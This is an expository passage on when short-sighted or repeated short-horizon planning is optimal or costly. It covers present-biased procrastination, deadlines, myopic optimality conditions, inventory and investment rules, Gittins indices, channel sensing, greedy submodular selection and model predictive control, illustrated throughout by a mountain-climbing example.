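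These stories each have their own set-up, so it is hard to tell from them how bad present bias can get in general. Kleinberg and Oren represent them all as graphs in which the nodes are states of progress, the arrows are steps with a cost, and no sequence of steps leads back to an earlier node. At each node, the agent adds up the cost of every path to the goal, counting the first step in full and multiplying the cost of all later steps by β. It takes the first step of the path with the smallest sum, then compares the paths again. The agent is naive, and there is no other discounting.

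In their first example, β is 1/2, so the agent counts effort beyond the next step at half. There are three routes. One takes 16, 2 and 2 units of effort, for a total of 20. The other two start with the same step of 8 and continue with either 8 and 8 or 2 and 16. At the start, the agent rates the effort of the three routes at 18, 16 and 17, so it takes the step of 8, planning to continue with 8 and 8. After that step, it rates this continuation at 12 and the other at 10, so it switches. Its total effort is 26, the highest of the three routes.

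Kleinberg and Oren measure the waste by requiring the agent to reach the goal and dividing its total effort by the least effort any path requires. This ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Suppose the agent can finish now with 1 unit of effort, or postpone with no effort while the effort needed to finish grows by a factor of 1.9. With β = 1/2, finishing after the next step always counts as 0.95 times the effort of finishing now, so the agent postpones. If it has to finish after ten postponements, it needs about 613 units of effort.

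Waste on this scale requires a structure that Kleinberg and Oren call a fan, a chain of states that each have their own way to the goal. Akerlof's box fits this structure because he could have sent it on any day. They prove that a graph with an exponentially large ratio must contain a fan that grows in proportion to the number of nodes, if one ignores the direction of the arrows and merges some connected nodes. One step can multiply the minimum remaining effort by at most 1/β, since the agent would otherwise have preferred the path that takes the least effort. To reach a state where finishing takes a great deal of effort, the agent must therefore pass through many states from which it could have finished with less. The mountain has only one way up, so a climber who had to reach the summit could not waste effort, and waste is possible there only because the climber may quit.

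Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, object that a fixed β makes the predictions too stark, with people either following the best plan or procrastinating indefinitely. They instead let β vary at random from step to step. On the mountain with free waiting and γ = 0.9, a naive climber with a constant β of 0.7 stays at camp 1 for ever. If β is instead 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability in each period, the climber moves up whenever it is 0.8 and reaches the summit after eight periods on average. Depending on how β varies, the waste in the worst graphs can still grow exponentially or stay within a constant factor. Gravin and colleagues also find that the waste is smaller on graphs where every step brings the agent closer to the goal.

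### Deadlines and commitment

Losing an option can help a biased agent, though it never helps an unbiased one. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who gives future effort and rewards half weight (β = 1/2) and has three weeks to complete two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and passing the course is worth 16. In the first week, she does neither project and plans to do one in each of the remaining weeks. In the second week, doing one project now and one later counts as 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both until the third week counts as 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits again. In the third week, doing both would take 9 units of effort for a reward that counts as 8, so she drops the course.

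If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student can no longer leave both until the end. She does one in each of the last two weeks and passes. The reward and the total work stay the same, but the deadline keeps her from building up a final stage that is too steep for her.

If the mountain has a closing date, a naive climber can't keep postponing the climb and eventually has to start or miss the chance. A climber with β = 0.5 waits until the last possible day and then goes all the way up. The deadline harms a climber with β = 0.17, who would otherwise have stayed at the base forever and made no effort. This climber sets off on the last day and turns back after 3 units of effort, because a deadline for starting doesn't make the later stages any easier.

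Giving the climber part of the prize early does not solve this either. If the climber receives 5 of the 20 on reaching camp 2, only 15 remain at the summit, and the β needed for the last stage rises from 0.2 to 0.267. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, people are also less likely to finish when they receive a fixed total benefit earlier, although they lose less by stopping.

A sophisticated climber with β = 0.17 would want to be unable to turn back, and might hire a guide who refuses to go down before the summit. Laibson (2015) calls this a *commitment*, meaning a restriction of one's own options that brings no other benefit. A penalty for turning back of slightly more than 0.6 would also work, because at camp 3 the last stage falls 0.6 short of being worthwhile. The climber would never incur the penalty. A naive climber sees no use for either arrangement.

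Choosing the right restriction for somebody else can be difficult. Kleinberg and Oren show that removing everything except the path the agent will eventually follow may stop it from starting. Their example is someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert player, later finds that too demanding, and becomes a contented amateur. If the amateur path had been the only one available, this person would never have begun. Kleinberg and Oren left open whether a designer can find a helpful set of options efficiently. *Time-inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find* (2019) studies the search for simple ways to motivate such an agent.

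The evidence for these models is mostly indirect. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as a sign that some people know their own bias, since a naive person would see no reason to join. They also point to people who repeatedly fail to quit smoking and still expect to have the willpower tomorrow, and conclude that most of us are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Delay alone is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased person may also wait for a day when the work will be easier. Neither *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* nor Kleinberg and Oren's paper tests its predictions on people. Kleinberg and Oren cite 2002 work by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch for the claim that deadlines help. A direct test of whether rising effort makes people give up would hold the total effort constant, vary how steeply it rises, and count how many people stop partway.

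## Problems in which the best immediate step is also the best long-run step

The climbers in the last two sections went wrong because they ignored the future or gave it too little weight. In many other problems, an agent can ignore the future and lose nothing. By Bellman's equation, this happens whenever the action with the largest immediate reward still has the highest total after we add each action's discounted future value to its immediate reward.

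Tesfatsion's *Global and Approximate Global Optimality of Myopic Economic Decisions* (1980) turns this into a general condition. In a deterministic problem, myopic choice is optimal if an action with a higher immediate reward never leads to a lower best attainable future reward. The mountain example violates this condition at the first step. With γ = 0.9, staying at the base has a higher immediate reward than climbing (0 versus −1) but a lower future value (4.48 versus 5.98).

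When outcomes are random, an action can have the higher average reward now but the lower average value later, even if reward and later value rise together in every outcome. Tesfatsion shows that myopic choice is safe if future value is an increasing linear function of current reward. If the relation is looser, the possible loss grows with the uncertainty and shrinks as current and future returns become more closely correlated. Tesfatsion therefore expects myopic choice to do better in production and investment problems, where good periods tend to lead to more good periods, than in consumption problems.

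### Actions that leave the future unchanged

In the simplest case, the agent's actions don't affect later states. For example, a commuter whose car makes no difference to the traffic can take the faster of two roads each morning. The future value is the same for both roads, so ignoring it doesn't change which one is best.

An action can also affect the future through what the agent learns from it. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes* (2017) considers an agent that repeatedly guesses a randomly changing quantity. If each period's value is independent of the one before, today's observation doesn't help predict tomorrow's value, and the myopic guess is optimal. If each value depends on the one before, the agent may benefit from making a worse guess today to gain information for later guesses.

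### Sobel's three conditions

Most actions do change the next state. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gives three conditions under which a one-period calculation is still enough:

- The reward is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action, r(s, a) = L(s) + K(a).
- The probabilities of the next state depend on the action but not on the present state.
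- The best action in the one-period problem remains available for ever.

Suppose a trader decides every evening where to put a market stall the next day. A place on the main square has a booking fee of 3 and brings in 10, and a place in a side street has a fee of 1 and brings in 5. Today's takings depend only on where the stall stands now, so tonight's decision cannot change them. Tomorrow's takings depend only on tonight's booking. We can therefore credit them to the booking, which gives every action a score:

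K(a) + γ × (average of L(s′) after action a)

With γ = 0.9, the square scores −3 + 9 = 6 and the side street scores −1 + 4.5 = 3.5. The trader's total discounted reward is today's takings plus the discounted scores of all later bookings. No booking affects the score of another, so the trader does best by booking the square every evening.

Sobel calls a solution myopic if it follows from a static problem, which is a broader definition than H = 1. An agent with H = 1 would compare only the fees and book the side street. The trader also has to consider tomorrow's takings, but nothing after that.

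On the mountain, the reward does not split into two parts, because climbing takes 1 unit of effort at the base and 4 at camp 3. If every stage took 2.5 units, the reward would split, but the climber would still stay at the base because the first stage would score −2.5 + 0.9 × 0 = −2.5. The one-period calculation fails because the mountain violates the second condition, since climbing leads to the summit from camp 3 but only to camp 1 from the base. If a lift went straight to the summit from anywhere for 10 units of effort, taking it would score −10 + 18 = 8, and the climber would take it even when using the one-period calculation.

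The third condition excludes cases in which a good action uses up later chances, as it would if the town let each trader onto the square only twice a month. *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* shows by example that Sobel's conditions are slightly too weak, and offers stronger ones that make myopic policies optimal from every initial state.

Few real problems meet such conditions exactly. *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations* (Kantawala, 2025) covers problems that meet them approximately, where the reward and the transition probabilities depart from the separable form by an amount proportional to a small number ε. Always choosing the action with the best one-period score then gives an average reward per period within a constant times ε of the optimum. If the trader's fee varied a little with the distance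 from the current place, booking the square every evening would still be nearly optimal. The constant depends on the problem and can be large. The result doesn't help the climber, because the mountain is far from separable.

The best immediate step is also the best long-run step in some other classes of problem. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* (Sobel, 1990) gives new conditions for this and applies them to fish farming and to competition through advertising. *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* covers problems in which the one-period reward is a homogeneous function of the state, meaning that scaling the state up scales the reward in a fixed way. Its examples come from investment and revenue management.

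### Stocking a shop

Inventory control is an older example of the same logic. In *Optimal Policy for a Multi-Product, Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem* (1965), Arthur Veinott considers a firm that orders several products while demand changes over time, with the cost of each order proportional to its size. He gives conditions under which the firm should use a *base-stock policy*, ordering up to a target level whenever stock is below it, and the targets are easy to calculate. He later published a correction because two of his theorems needed a stronger assumption to hold.

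In an example from the lecture notes *Inventory management (revisted)*, 50 customers each buy one unit with probability 0.4 in each period, so demand averages 20. Each unit costs 1 to buy, each unit left over at the end of a period costs 2 to hold, and each unit short costs 5. Customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery. The discount factor is 0.9.

Stocking one more unit costs 1 now but saves the shop from buying one next period, a saving worth 0.9, so the net cost is 0.1. If the unit stays unsold, it adds a discounted holding cost of 1.8, and if it sells, it saves a discounted shortage cost of 4.5. The extra unit is worth buying as long as its chance of staying unsold is below 4.4/6.3, or about 0.698. That chance is about 0.67 for the 22nd unit and 0.77 for the 23rd, so the target is 22.

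This calculation uses only one period's demand, yet its target is right for an endless future. The reason is clearest when the action is defined as the stock level after ordering. The purchase cost is then the new level minus the old one, so it separates into one part that depends on the action and another that depends on the state. The next stock is the chosen level minus demand, whatever the stock was before. Because demand is never negative, a shop that has filled its shelf to 22 never starts the next period above 22, so it can always return to its target. The notes openly leave one half of the result unproved. Sobel's argument proves that half for a shop that starts at or below the target, because no policy can beat the one-period optimum in any period and ordering up to the target achieves that optimum in every period.

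The shop may be left with too much stock if its target falls. A seller of winter coats who stocks up in February as if demand will continue may have far more coats in March than the March target. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* explains that the myopic rule values leftover stock at its full purchase price. This value is correct if the leftovers replace units the shop would have bought anyway. Earlier work showed that the rule is optimal when demand increases over time. If demand is steady but the shop will close on a known date, the rule gives only an upper limit on the right stock level, because stock left over at closing doesn't replace a later purchase.

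The argument also fails if each delivery carries a fixed charge. The shop pays the charge only if the new stock level differs from the old one, so the cost no longer splits into separate terms for the two levels, and it may be worth ordering several periods' stock at once. With more than one product, extra stock of one can change how much the shop should hold of another. Ignall and Veinott (1969), in *Optimality of Myopic Inventory Policies for Several Substitute Products*, find conditions under which minimising the current period's expected cost is still optimal from any initial stock.

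### Machines that the firm can resell

In 1964, the economist Kenneth Arrow published an investment rule that requires almost no foresight, even when a firm is buying a machine that will last for years. *Optimal Capital Policy with Irreversible Investment* (Arrow, 1966) restates the rule and examines where it fails.

Arrow's rule applies when the firm can buy and sell machines at the same market price. The firm should then own just enough machines that one more would earn only what it costs to own at that moment. That cost is the interest on the machine's price, plus wear, plus any fall in the price. The firm needs to forecast only the machine's price in the immediate future, not demand or technology, because it can buy a machine, use it for a short time and sell it again.

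Arrow argues that a buyer is right to turn down a machine that will earn a great deal in ten years but too little today, because the buyer can get it later. If a machine's profits lie mostly in the distant future, buying it now may beat never buying it, but buying it later is better still. This argument doesn't apply to the climber, because waiting at the base doesn't bring the summit any closer, and the climber has to make the effort first to have the prize later.

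The resale price also removes the need to look ahead, because it already reflects what other buyers expect the machine to earn. Suppose a climber at camp 1 could sell the position for 6.64, its value in the first section's table. Even someone who ignored the summit would then use 1 unit of effort to climb the first stage and sell. Being able to walk back down would not give them the same reason to climb, because descending doesn't recover the effort.

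Many machines have little resale value, which may be because installation costs can't be recovered or because the machines are too specialised for other firms. Arrow takes the extreme case in which resale is impossible and finds that the best policy alternates between "free intervals", when the firm follows the myopic rule exactly, and "blocked intervals", when it buys nothing. A blocked interval can begin while another machine would still be profitable by the myopic rule.

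For example, if a machine costs 100 and never wears out, and interest is 10 per cent, holding it costs 10 a year. It would earn 13 a year during a two-year boom and 4 a year during the two-year slump that follows, after which the firm would want it anyway. If the firm can resell the machine, it buys now, gains 3 a year during the boom and sells before the slump. If it can't, buying now instead of after the slump brings net returns of 3, 3, −6 and −6 over the four years. Discounted at 10 per cent, these add up to about −3.4, so the firm should wait. If the slump lasted only one year, the sum would be about +0.7 and the firm should buy now.

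Arrow predicts that, at any moment, a firm either has the amount of capital given by the myopic rule or is investing nothing. Investment should also stop abruptly shortly before an expected peak in business, while current profits still look good. He does not test these predictions against data, which would also require an account of how firms form their expectations.

Biswas, in *Non-optimality of the Myopic*, extends the warning about capital that has only one use to an economy with two sectors that cannot move capital between them. If both sectors start with little capital, a myopic rule that expects present conditions to continue does not allocate investment optimally. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* emphasises that waiting has a further advantage when the future is uncertain, because the firm may learn about prices and costs before it commits.

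### Investing with logarithmic utility

An investor who cares only about wealth at some distant date, and values that wealth by its logarithm, can invest optimally without a long plan by choosing the best investment for each period alone. Tesfatsion traces results of this type to Jan Mossin (1968) and Nils Hakansson (1971), who worked out which attitudes to risk make the best short-term and long-term choices the same.

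The reason is that wealth multiplies and logarithms turn products into sums. If wealth grows by the factors g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_T, then

log(final wealth) = log(initial wealth) + log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log g_T

Today's investment affects only today's growth factor. It changes how much money the investor will have tomorrow, but the best fraction to put into each asset doesn't depend on that amount. The investor can therefore maximise the expected value of each term separately, as long as their own trades don't affect the market.

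Suppose a bet wins with probability 0.6 and pays an amount equal to the stake. An investor who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth should stake the fraction f that maximises 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f), which is 0.2. This fraction is the same in every round, regardless of how many rounds remain or how earlier bets turned out.

The result depends on the investor's goal. Suppose an investor has 1 unit of money, needs 4 after two rounds of this bet, and has no use for any smaller amount. No first-round bet can produce 4, so an investor who looks only one round ahead sees no reason to bet. Yet staking everything in both rounds reaches 4 with probability 0.36. As with the mountain, the first step is useless unless a second one follows.

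### Choosing among several projects

Suppose an agent has several projects and can work on one in each period, while the others stay unchanged. If the reward from each project can only decline as the agent works on it, it is optimal to always choose the project with the highest immediate reward.

Suppose project A gives rewards of 10, 6 and 3 in its first three periods of work, and project B gives 8, 7 and 1. Because the agent discounts later rewards, it wants the largest ones first. Always taking the larger available reward gives 10, 8, 7, 6, 3, 1. All six rewards are then in descending order, so no schedule can do better. The agent can follow this order only because the rewards within each project also descend. On the mountain, the rewards are −1, −2, −3, −4 and then 20, so the largest comes last and the agent cannot collect it sooner.

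For projects whose rewards may rise, the right quantity to compare is the *Gittins index*, named after the British statistician John Gittins. We imagine working on a project for some time and then stopping, and divide the expected discounted reward by the expected discounted time. The index is the largest ratio that any rule for stopping can achieve:

G = max over stopping rules τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

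Here τ is the number of periods worked and E is the average over chance outcomes. By Gittins's theorem, an agent with a constant γ and an endless future does best by always working on the project with the highest index. The agent can calculate each project's index without considering the others. If no project's rewards ever rise, continuing past the first period cannot raise the ratio, so each project's index is its current reward. The agent then does best by choosing myopically, working on the project with the highest current reward.

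On the mountain, stopping before the prize gives a negative ratio, so the best rule is to continue until the prize. From the base with γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 4.976 and the discounted time is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.0951. The index is the ratio of the two, about 1.215 per period.

| Position | Immediate reward | Discounted reward up to the prize | Discounted time | Gittins index |
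|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 4.976 | 4.0951 | 1.215 |
| Camp 1 | −2 | 6.64 | 3.439 | 1.931 |
| Camp 2 | −3 | 9.6 | 2.71 | 3.542 |
| Camp 3 | −4 | 14 | 1.9 | 7.368 |
| Summit | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Suppose the alternative to climbing is a job that pays 1.2 per period forever and stays open while the climber is away. The job is worth 12 in total and the climb 4.976, but under the index rule the climber should still climb first, because the climb followed by the job is worth 4.976 + 0.59049 × 12, or about 12.06. If the wage is 1.25, the job alone is worth 12.5 and the climb followed by the job about 12.36, so the climber should take the job and keep it. The index rises at every camp, so a climber who chooses the mountain over a steady wage will not turn back for that wage later.

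The theorem requires that the other projects stay unchanged while one is worked on, and that switching between projects carries no penalty. *Optimal myopic policies and index policies for stochastic scheduling problems* (1994) gives a condition under which myopic choice is optimal when scheduling jobs under uncertainty, and an index rule for an infinite horizon.

### Choosing a radio channel

Problems are much harder when projects change while the agent is not working on them. Researchers call these problems *restless bandits*, and no simple form of the best policy is known for them in general. But engineers have found that myopic choice is optimal in one practical example, in which a radio transmitter looks for a free channel.

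Each channel is either good or bad, and its condition changes at random between periods. The transmitter can check only some of the channels, and it learns nothing about the rest. It gains 1 unit for each good channel it uses. The myopic policy checks the channels most likely to be good now. This might be a mistake, because checking a less promising channel could provide more useful information for later.

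*Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (Liu, Liu and Ahmad, 2013) brings together conditions under which a transmitter does best in the long run by checking the channels with the highest expected immediate reward. The analysis assumes that all channels switch between good and bad with the same probabilities and that checking is always accurate. If the transmitter can use every good channel it finds, and a good channel is at least as likely as a bad one to be good next period, this myopic policy is optimal over any finite number of periods for every discount factor up to 1.

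In this case, the policy is easy to carry out. The transmitter keeps the channels in a list, moves those it finds good to the front and those it finds bad to the end, and checks from the front again. As *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2007) points out, the transmitter doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. If it checks one channel at a time, it stays on a good channel until it turns bad, then tries the next in the list.

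If good channels are more likely than bad ones to be bad next period, Liu and colleagues guarantee that the myopic policy is optimal over a finite horizon only under a stricter condition, that the discount factor γ is at most 1/2. At γ = 1/2, all later periods together have the same weight as the present one, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. A gain now can therefore offset losses of up to the same size in every later period.

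A discount factor this low does not make myopic choice safe in other problems. On the mountain with a prize of 2,000, an agent with γ = 0.5 should climb, because 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.163. The channel problem is different because no single period can bring a reward large enough to make up for its small weight.

The guarantee also weakens if the transmitter can check more channels than it can use. Say a good channel stays good with probability 0.8 and a bad one becomes good with probability 0.4. If the transmitter checks two channels and uses one, the theorem covers discount factors only up to (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.4), or 1/3. With three checks, the limit falls to 1/9. The extra checks let the transmitter explore, which can be worth more than a slightly better chance of success now. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the myopic policy may still be optimal at higher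 discount factors.

Real channels have more than two levels of quality. *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels* (Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2013) proves a similar result for a transmitter that uses one channel at a time. The proof requires that better channels tend to stay better, that the transmitter can always rank the channels by quality, and that the rewards for different levels are far enough apart. The last condition ensures that choosing the best channel now gains more than it can lose later. In the paper's five-level example, neighbouring rewards differ by 1, which is more than the largest gap required, about 0.78. The paper also shows that under one version of its conditions the myopic policy is the same as the Gittins index rule, although that rule is not optimal for restless problems in general.

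### Diminishing returns

In some problems, the agent builds a collection one item at a time, and only the final collection matters. A myopic agent adds whichever item improves the collection most at each step. Computer scientists call this a *greedy* algorithm.

When each item has a fixed value and only some combinations are allowed, a greedy method always adds the most valuable item it still can. This is optimal if the allowed sets form a *matroid*, which means that removing items from an allowed set always leaves an allowed set, and that whenever one allowed set is smaller than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one and the result is still allowed. Sets of roads between towns that contain no loops form a matroid, so a planner can build the most valuable loop-free network by always adding the most valuable road that closes no loop.

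The second requirement prevents an early choice from blocking too many later ones. Suppose a buyer can have either one item worth 3 or two others worth 2 each. The greedy buyer takes the item worth 3 and misses the pair worth 4. This breaks the requirement because the one-item set is smaller than the two-item set, but neither item from the pair can be added to it. The mountain already breaks the first requirement because, if we treat each stage and the prize as items, the full set is allowed but the prize without the stages is not.

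An item's value often depends on what the agent already has. For example, a new transmitter adds less if its area overlaps with those of the others. A function that assigns a value to each set is *submodular* if adding an item to a set never increases the value by more than adding the same item to a smaller set contained in it. If extra items also never reduce the value and the empty set has value zero, a greedy agent that picks k items gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best value possible with k items.

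The proof is short. At any point, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap between the agent's present value and the best value. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those items separately to the present set total at least the whole gap. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy agent's pick does at least as well. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is never more than 1/e.

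Suppose an agent can build two transmitters to serve six houses. One site reaches houses 1 to 3, another reaches houses 4 to 6, and a third reaches houses 2 to 5. The greedy agent builds at the third site first because it reaches four houses, so the second transmitter adds only one. Its two transmitters serve five houses, while the first two sites together would serve all six. With two picks, a greedy agent is guaranteed at least 75 per cent of the best possible total, or 4.5 of the six houses here.

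Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause extended the guarantee in 2011 to agents that see the result of each pick before making the next, such as whether a newly built transmitter works. The guarantee holds if an item's expected gain, given what the agent has observed so far, never rises as the agent observes more, and if extra items never reduce the expected value. Adaptive greedy choice then achieves, on average, at least 63 per cent of the value of the best adaptive policy with the same number of picks.

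All these guarantees fail if the reward comes only at the last step. Suppose an agent may pick two items from a table with two keys and two coins. Each coin is worth 1. The keys are worth nothing separately, but together they open a safe containing 100. A coin adds 1 and a first key adds 0, so a greedy agent takes one coin and then the other, ending up with 2 out of a possible 100. It would still get 2 if the safe contained a million, so greedy choice can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best total. The keys violate submodularity because a key adds nothing to an empty hand but 100 to a hand that already holds the other key. An agent that compared pairs of items would take both keys.

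## When repeated short plans give good long-run results

Receding-horizon planning, in which an agent plans again after every step, can succeed in many problems where myopic choice fails, including some in which things must get worse first. Control engineers, who call it *model predictive control*, have studied it in the most detail, because a controller may have to run a machine indefinitely but can compute only short plans. In *Deterministic Stabilizing and Economic MPC*, Grüne (2021) traces the method to work by A. I. Propoi in 1963 and cites a 2005 count of more than 9,000 industrial applications in Germany.

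Each plan minimises the total cost over the next H periods. A longer horizon takes more computing, so engineers want to know how short H can safely be.

### Problems with a target

In the simplest problems, the controller must bring a system to a target state and keep it there. The cost per period is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. A common choice of cost is the squared distance from the target plus the squared effort.

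The mountain becomes such a problem if we drop the prize and charge the climber 4 units for food and shelter in every period before reaching the summit, and nothing once there. With the effort added, the four stages of the climb cost 5, 6, 7 and 8, or 26 in total. Staying at the base for six periods costs 24, so an agent with H = 6 stays. It faces the same comparison in every later period, so it never leaves and its total cost grows without limit. Staying for seven periods costs 28, so an agent with H = 7 climbs.

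Grüne gives a test that can identify a safe horizon without simulating what the agent will do. It uses a number B such that, from every state and over every horizon, the lowest possible total cost is at most B times the lowest possible cost of the present period alone. On the mountain with living costs, the base is the worst case. The lowest total cost there never exceeds 26 and the lowest present cost is 4, so B is 6.5.

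If such a B exists, repeated short plans bring the system to the target whenever

H > 2 + ln(B − 1) / (ln B − ln(B − 1))

The total cost is then at most the optimum divided by α, where

α = 1 − (B − 1)^H / (B^(H−1) − (B − 1)^(H−1))

With B = 2, H must be greater than 2. At H = 3, α is 1 − 1/(4 − 1) = 2/3, so the agent's cost is at most one and a half times the lowest possible cost.

| B | H | α | Total cost is at most |
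|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 (shortest safe horizon) | 0.67 | 1.5 times the optimum |
| 2 | 5 | 0.93 | 1.07 times |
| 5 | 9 (shortest safe horizon) | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 5 | 15 | 0.82 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 23 (shortest safe horizon) | 0.02 | 59 times |
| 10 | 40 | 0.85 | 1.2 times |

For large B, the shortest safe horizon grows roughly in proportion to B ln B. At that horizon the limit on the cost can be very weak, but it improves quickly as H increases.

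To see why the test works, let V be the cost of the agent's current plan and c the cost it incurs in the present period. Suppose V falls by at least αc every time the agent acts. Then α times the total cost incurred cannot exceed the cost of the first plan. That plan covers fewer periods than an endless future, so its cost is no higher than the optimum over that future. The total cost incurred is therefore at most that optimum divided by α. Because the total is finite, the cost per period must also shrink towards zero, which takes the system to the target.

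It remains to show that V falls. The H costs in a plan add up to at most B times the cheapest present cost. If H is at least B, some later period in the plan therefore costs at most B/H times that amount. After taking the first step, the agent could follow the old plan as far as this cheap period and then continue in the best way from there. By the definition of B, the rest would cost at most B times the cheap period's cost, where the old plan had already allowed for that cost once. So planning one period further adds at most (B − 1) × B/H times c, and V falls by at least

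[1 − B(B − 1)/H] × c

For B = 5, this simple argument requires H = 21. *Approximation properties of receding horizon optimal control* (Grüne, 2016) compares two more careful estimates, which require H = 15 and H = 9. The formula that gives 9 is the best possible if you know only B. For any horizon below its threshold, there is a problem that satisfies the condition on B but in which the agent doesn't settle at the target.

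A particular problem may need a shorter horizon than the worst problem with the same B. On the mountain with living costs, the test with B = 6.5 requires H = 13, although H = 7 is enough. Grüne also gives a finer version of the test, with a separate limit for each horizon. The climber's cost over k periods need never exceed 4k, so the limits are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for horizons of 2 to 6, and 6.5 after that. With these limits, α is 0 up to H = 6 and about 0.10 at H = 7, the horizon at which the agent sets off. The limit on the total cost is still loose, at about ten times the optimum, whereas the agent with H = 7 achieves the optimal cost of 26.

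The test can't help with the original mountain, because staying at the base has zero cost. The test counts any such state as a target, so it gives the climber no reason to leave.

### Why overshoot matters more than speed

B combines two features of a problem that affect the necessary horizon very differently. Suppose that from any state the agent can act so that the cost k periods later is at most

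C × σ^k × (cheapest present cost)

The number C measures the *overshoot*, which is how far the cost per period must rise above its starting level on the way to the target. The number σ, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the cost eventually falls, and a smaller σ means a faster fall. Over a long horizon, the costs add up to at most C/(1 − σ) times the lowest present cost, so we can use C/(1 − σ) as B. The finer test adds up only the terms within each horizon.

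| Overshoot C | Decay σ | B | Shortest H that passes the finer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 11 |

With C = 1, the cost can start to fall at once. Even if it falls by only 1 per cent per period, a plan covering this period and the next is long enough to show the improvement. With C = 3, the cost may have to triple first, so the plan must be long enough to include the later reductions that offset the rise. A faster fall allows a shorter plan, but C = 3 would still require H = 4 even if σ were almost zero.

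Speed does affect how high the agent's cost can be. At H = 2, α is 0.19 for σ = 0.9 but only about 0.02 for σ = 0.99, so the slower system is sure to reach the target, but its cost could be up to 50 times the lowest possible.

Overshoot can also depend on the choice of cost function. In one of Grüne's simulations, a controller moves a large crowd of randomly drifting particles from one region to another, giving every particle the same push. A horizon of 2 is enough, although the overshoot seems to be about 2 for some starting positions. Grüne explains that a different cost function gives exactly the same optimal paths with an overshoot arbitrarily close to 1. With that function, the theory predicts that a horizon of 2 works.

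Carrying out several steps of each plan before planning again can also help. *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (2010) examines this for a controller that must balance a pendulum upright on a moving cart, using plans of 70 steps. If the controller carries out one to four steps before planning again, the estimated α is negative at some point, so there is no guarantee, although this doesn't prove that the pendulum will fall. With five to ten steps, the estimated α stays positive. Following each plan for longer gives an agent less opportunity to abandon it, but also makes the agent slower to respond to disturbances. The agent that always waited one more period for a growing prize would have reached the summit if it had carried out two steps of each plan instead of one.

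### The car and the mountains

In Grüne's main example of overshoot, a car must drive around a mountain range. The road is an ellipse, twice as wide from west to east as it is long from north to south. The car starts at the northernmost point, and its target is the southernmost point, 1 unit away in a straight line. It can drive in only one direction and cover only a limited stretch of road per period. The cost is the car's squared straight-line distance from the target plus the square of its movement along the road.

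The road first takes the car away from the target. The squared distance rises from 1 to 4/3 and drops below 1 only when the car is well past the easternmost point. With a short horizon, the plan covers the rise but not enough of the fall to offset it, so the car stays where it started. In Grüne's simulations, the car reaches the target when the horizon is long enough.

Grüne's remedy is to change the cost function while keeping the road and the horizon the same. He multiplies the squared north–south distance by 5, so progress southwards counts for more than the detour to the east.

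| Car's north–south position | Squared distance from the target | With weight 5 on north–south distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | 1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 3.56 |
| 0.17 | 1.33 | 3.11 |
| 0 (easternmost point) | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| −0.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| −0.5 (target) | 0 | 0 |

With the new weight, this part of the cost falls at every step, and H = 2 is enough. Any weight of at least 2 would remove the rise, but an agent with H = 2 needs a weight above 4, because the road runs almost due east at first and the small gain from moving south must also exceed the cost of movement.

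A good cost function therefore has to reflect how the system can move. In another of Grüne's examples, a controller must bring a quantity that varies along a line, somewhat like the temperature along a rod, to zero everywhere. If the controller can act at every point, it has to counteract the slopes in the profile, so a steep profile requires a lot of effort even when its values are small. Adding the slopes to the cost function makes the starting cost reflect this effort, which reduces the overshoot. If the controller can act only at the two ends, it has to create steep slopes for a while to succeed. Penalising slopes would make this necessary step look worse, and Grüne expects the cost function without slopes to do better.

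A designer may change the weights in this way only if the cost function is a means of getting the system to its target. The car's designer cares about arrival and can choose any cost function that produces it. The climber's effort, however, matters in itself. Reducing its weight would get the climber to the summit even if the summit were not worth the effort.

Wheeled vehicles often have to move away from a place to reach it. A car cannot move sideways, so a driver who wants to park in a gap directly beside it has to drive forwards first. *Model Predictive Control* (2026) studies repeated short plans for systems with this kind of restriction, without adding an estimate of what happens after the plan ends. Engineers can also add such an estimate, as *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) describes for a car that suddenly has to swerve.

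### Problems without a target

Often nobody has chosen a target state in advance. For example, the goal may be to run a factory cheaply for years, and the best state to run it in depends on the costs. Repeated short plans can still work if every good long plan leads to the same state.

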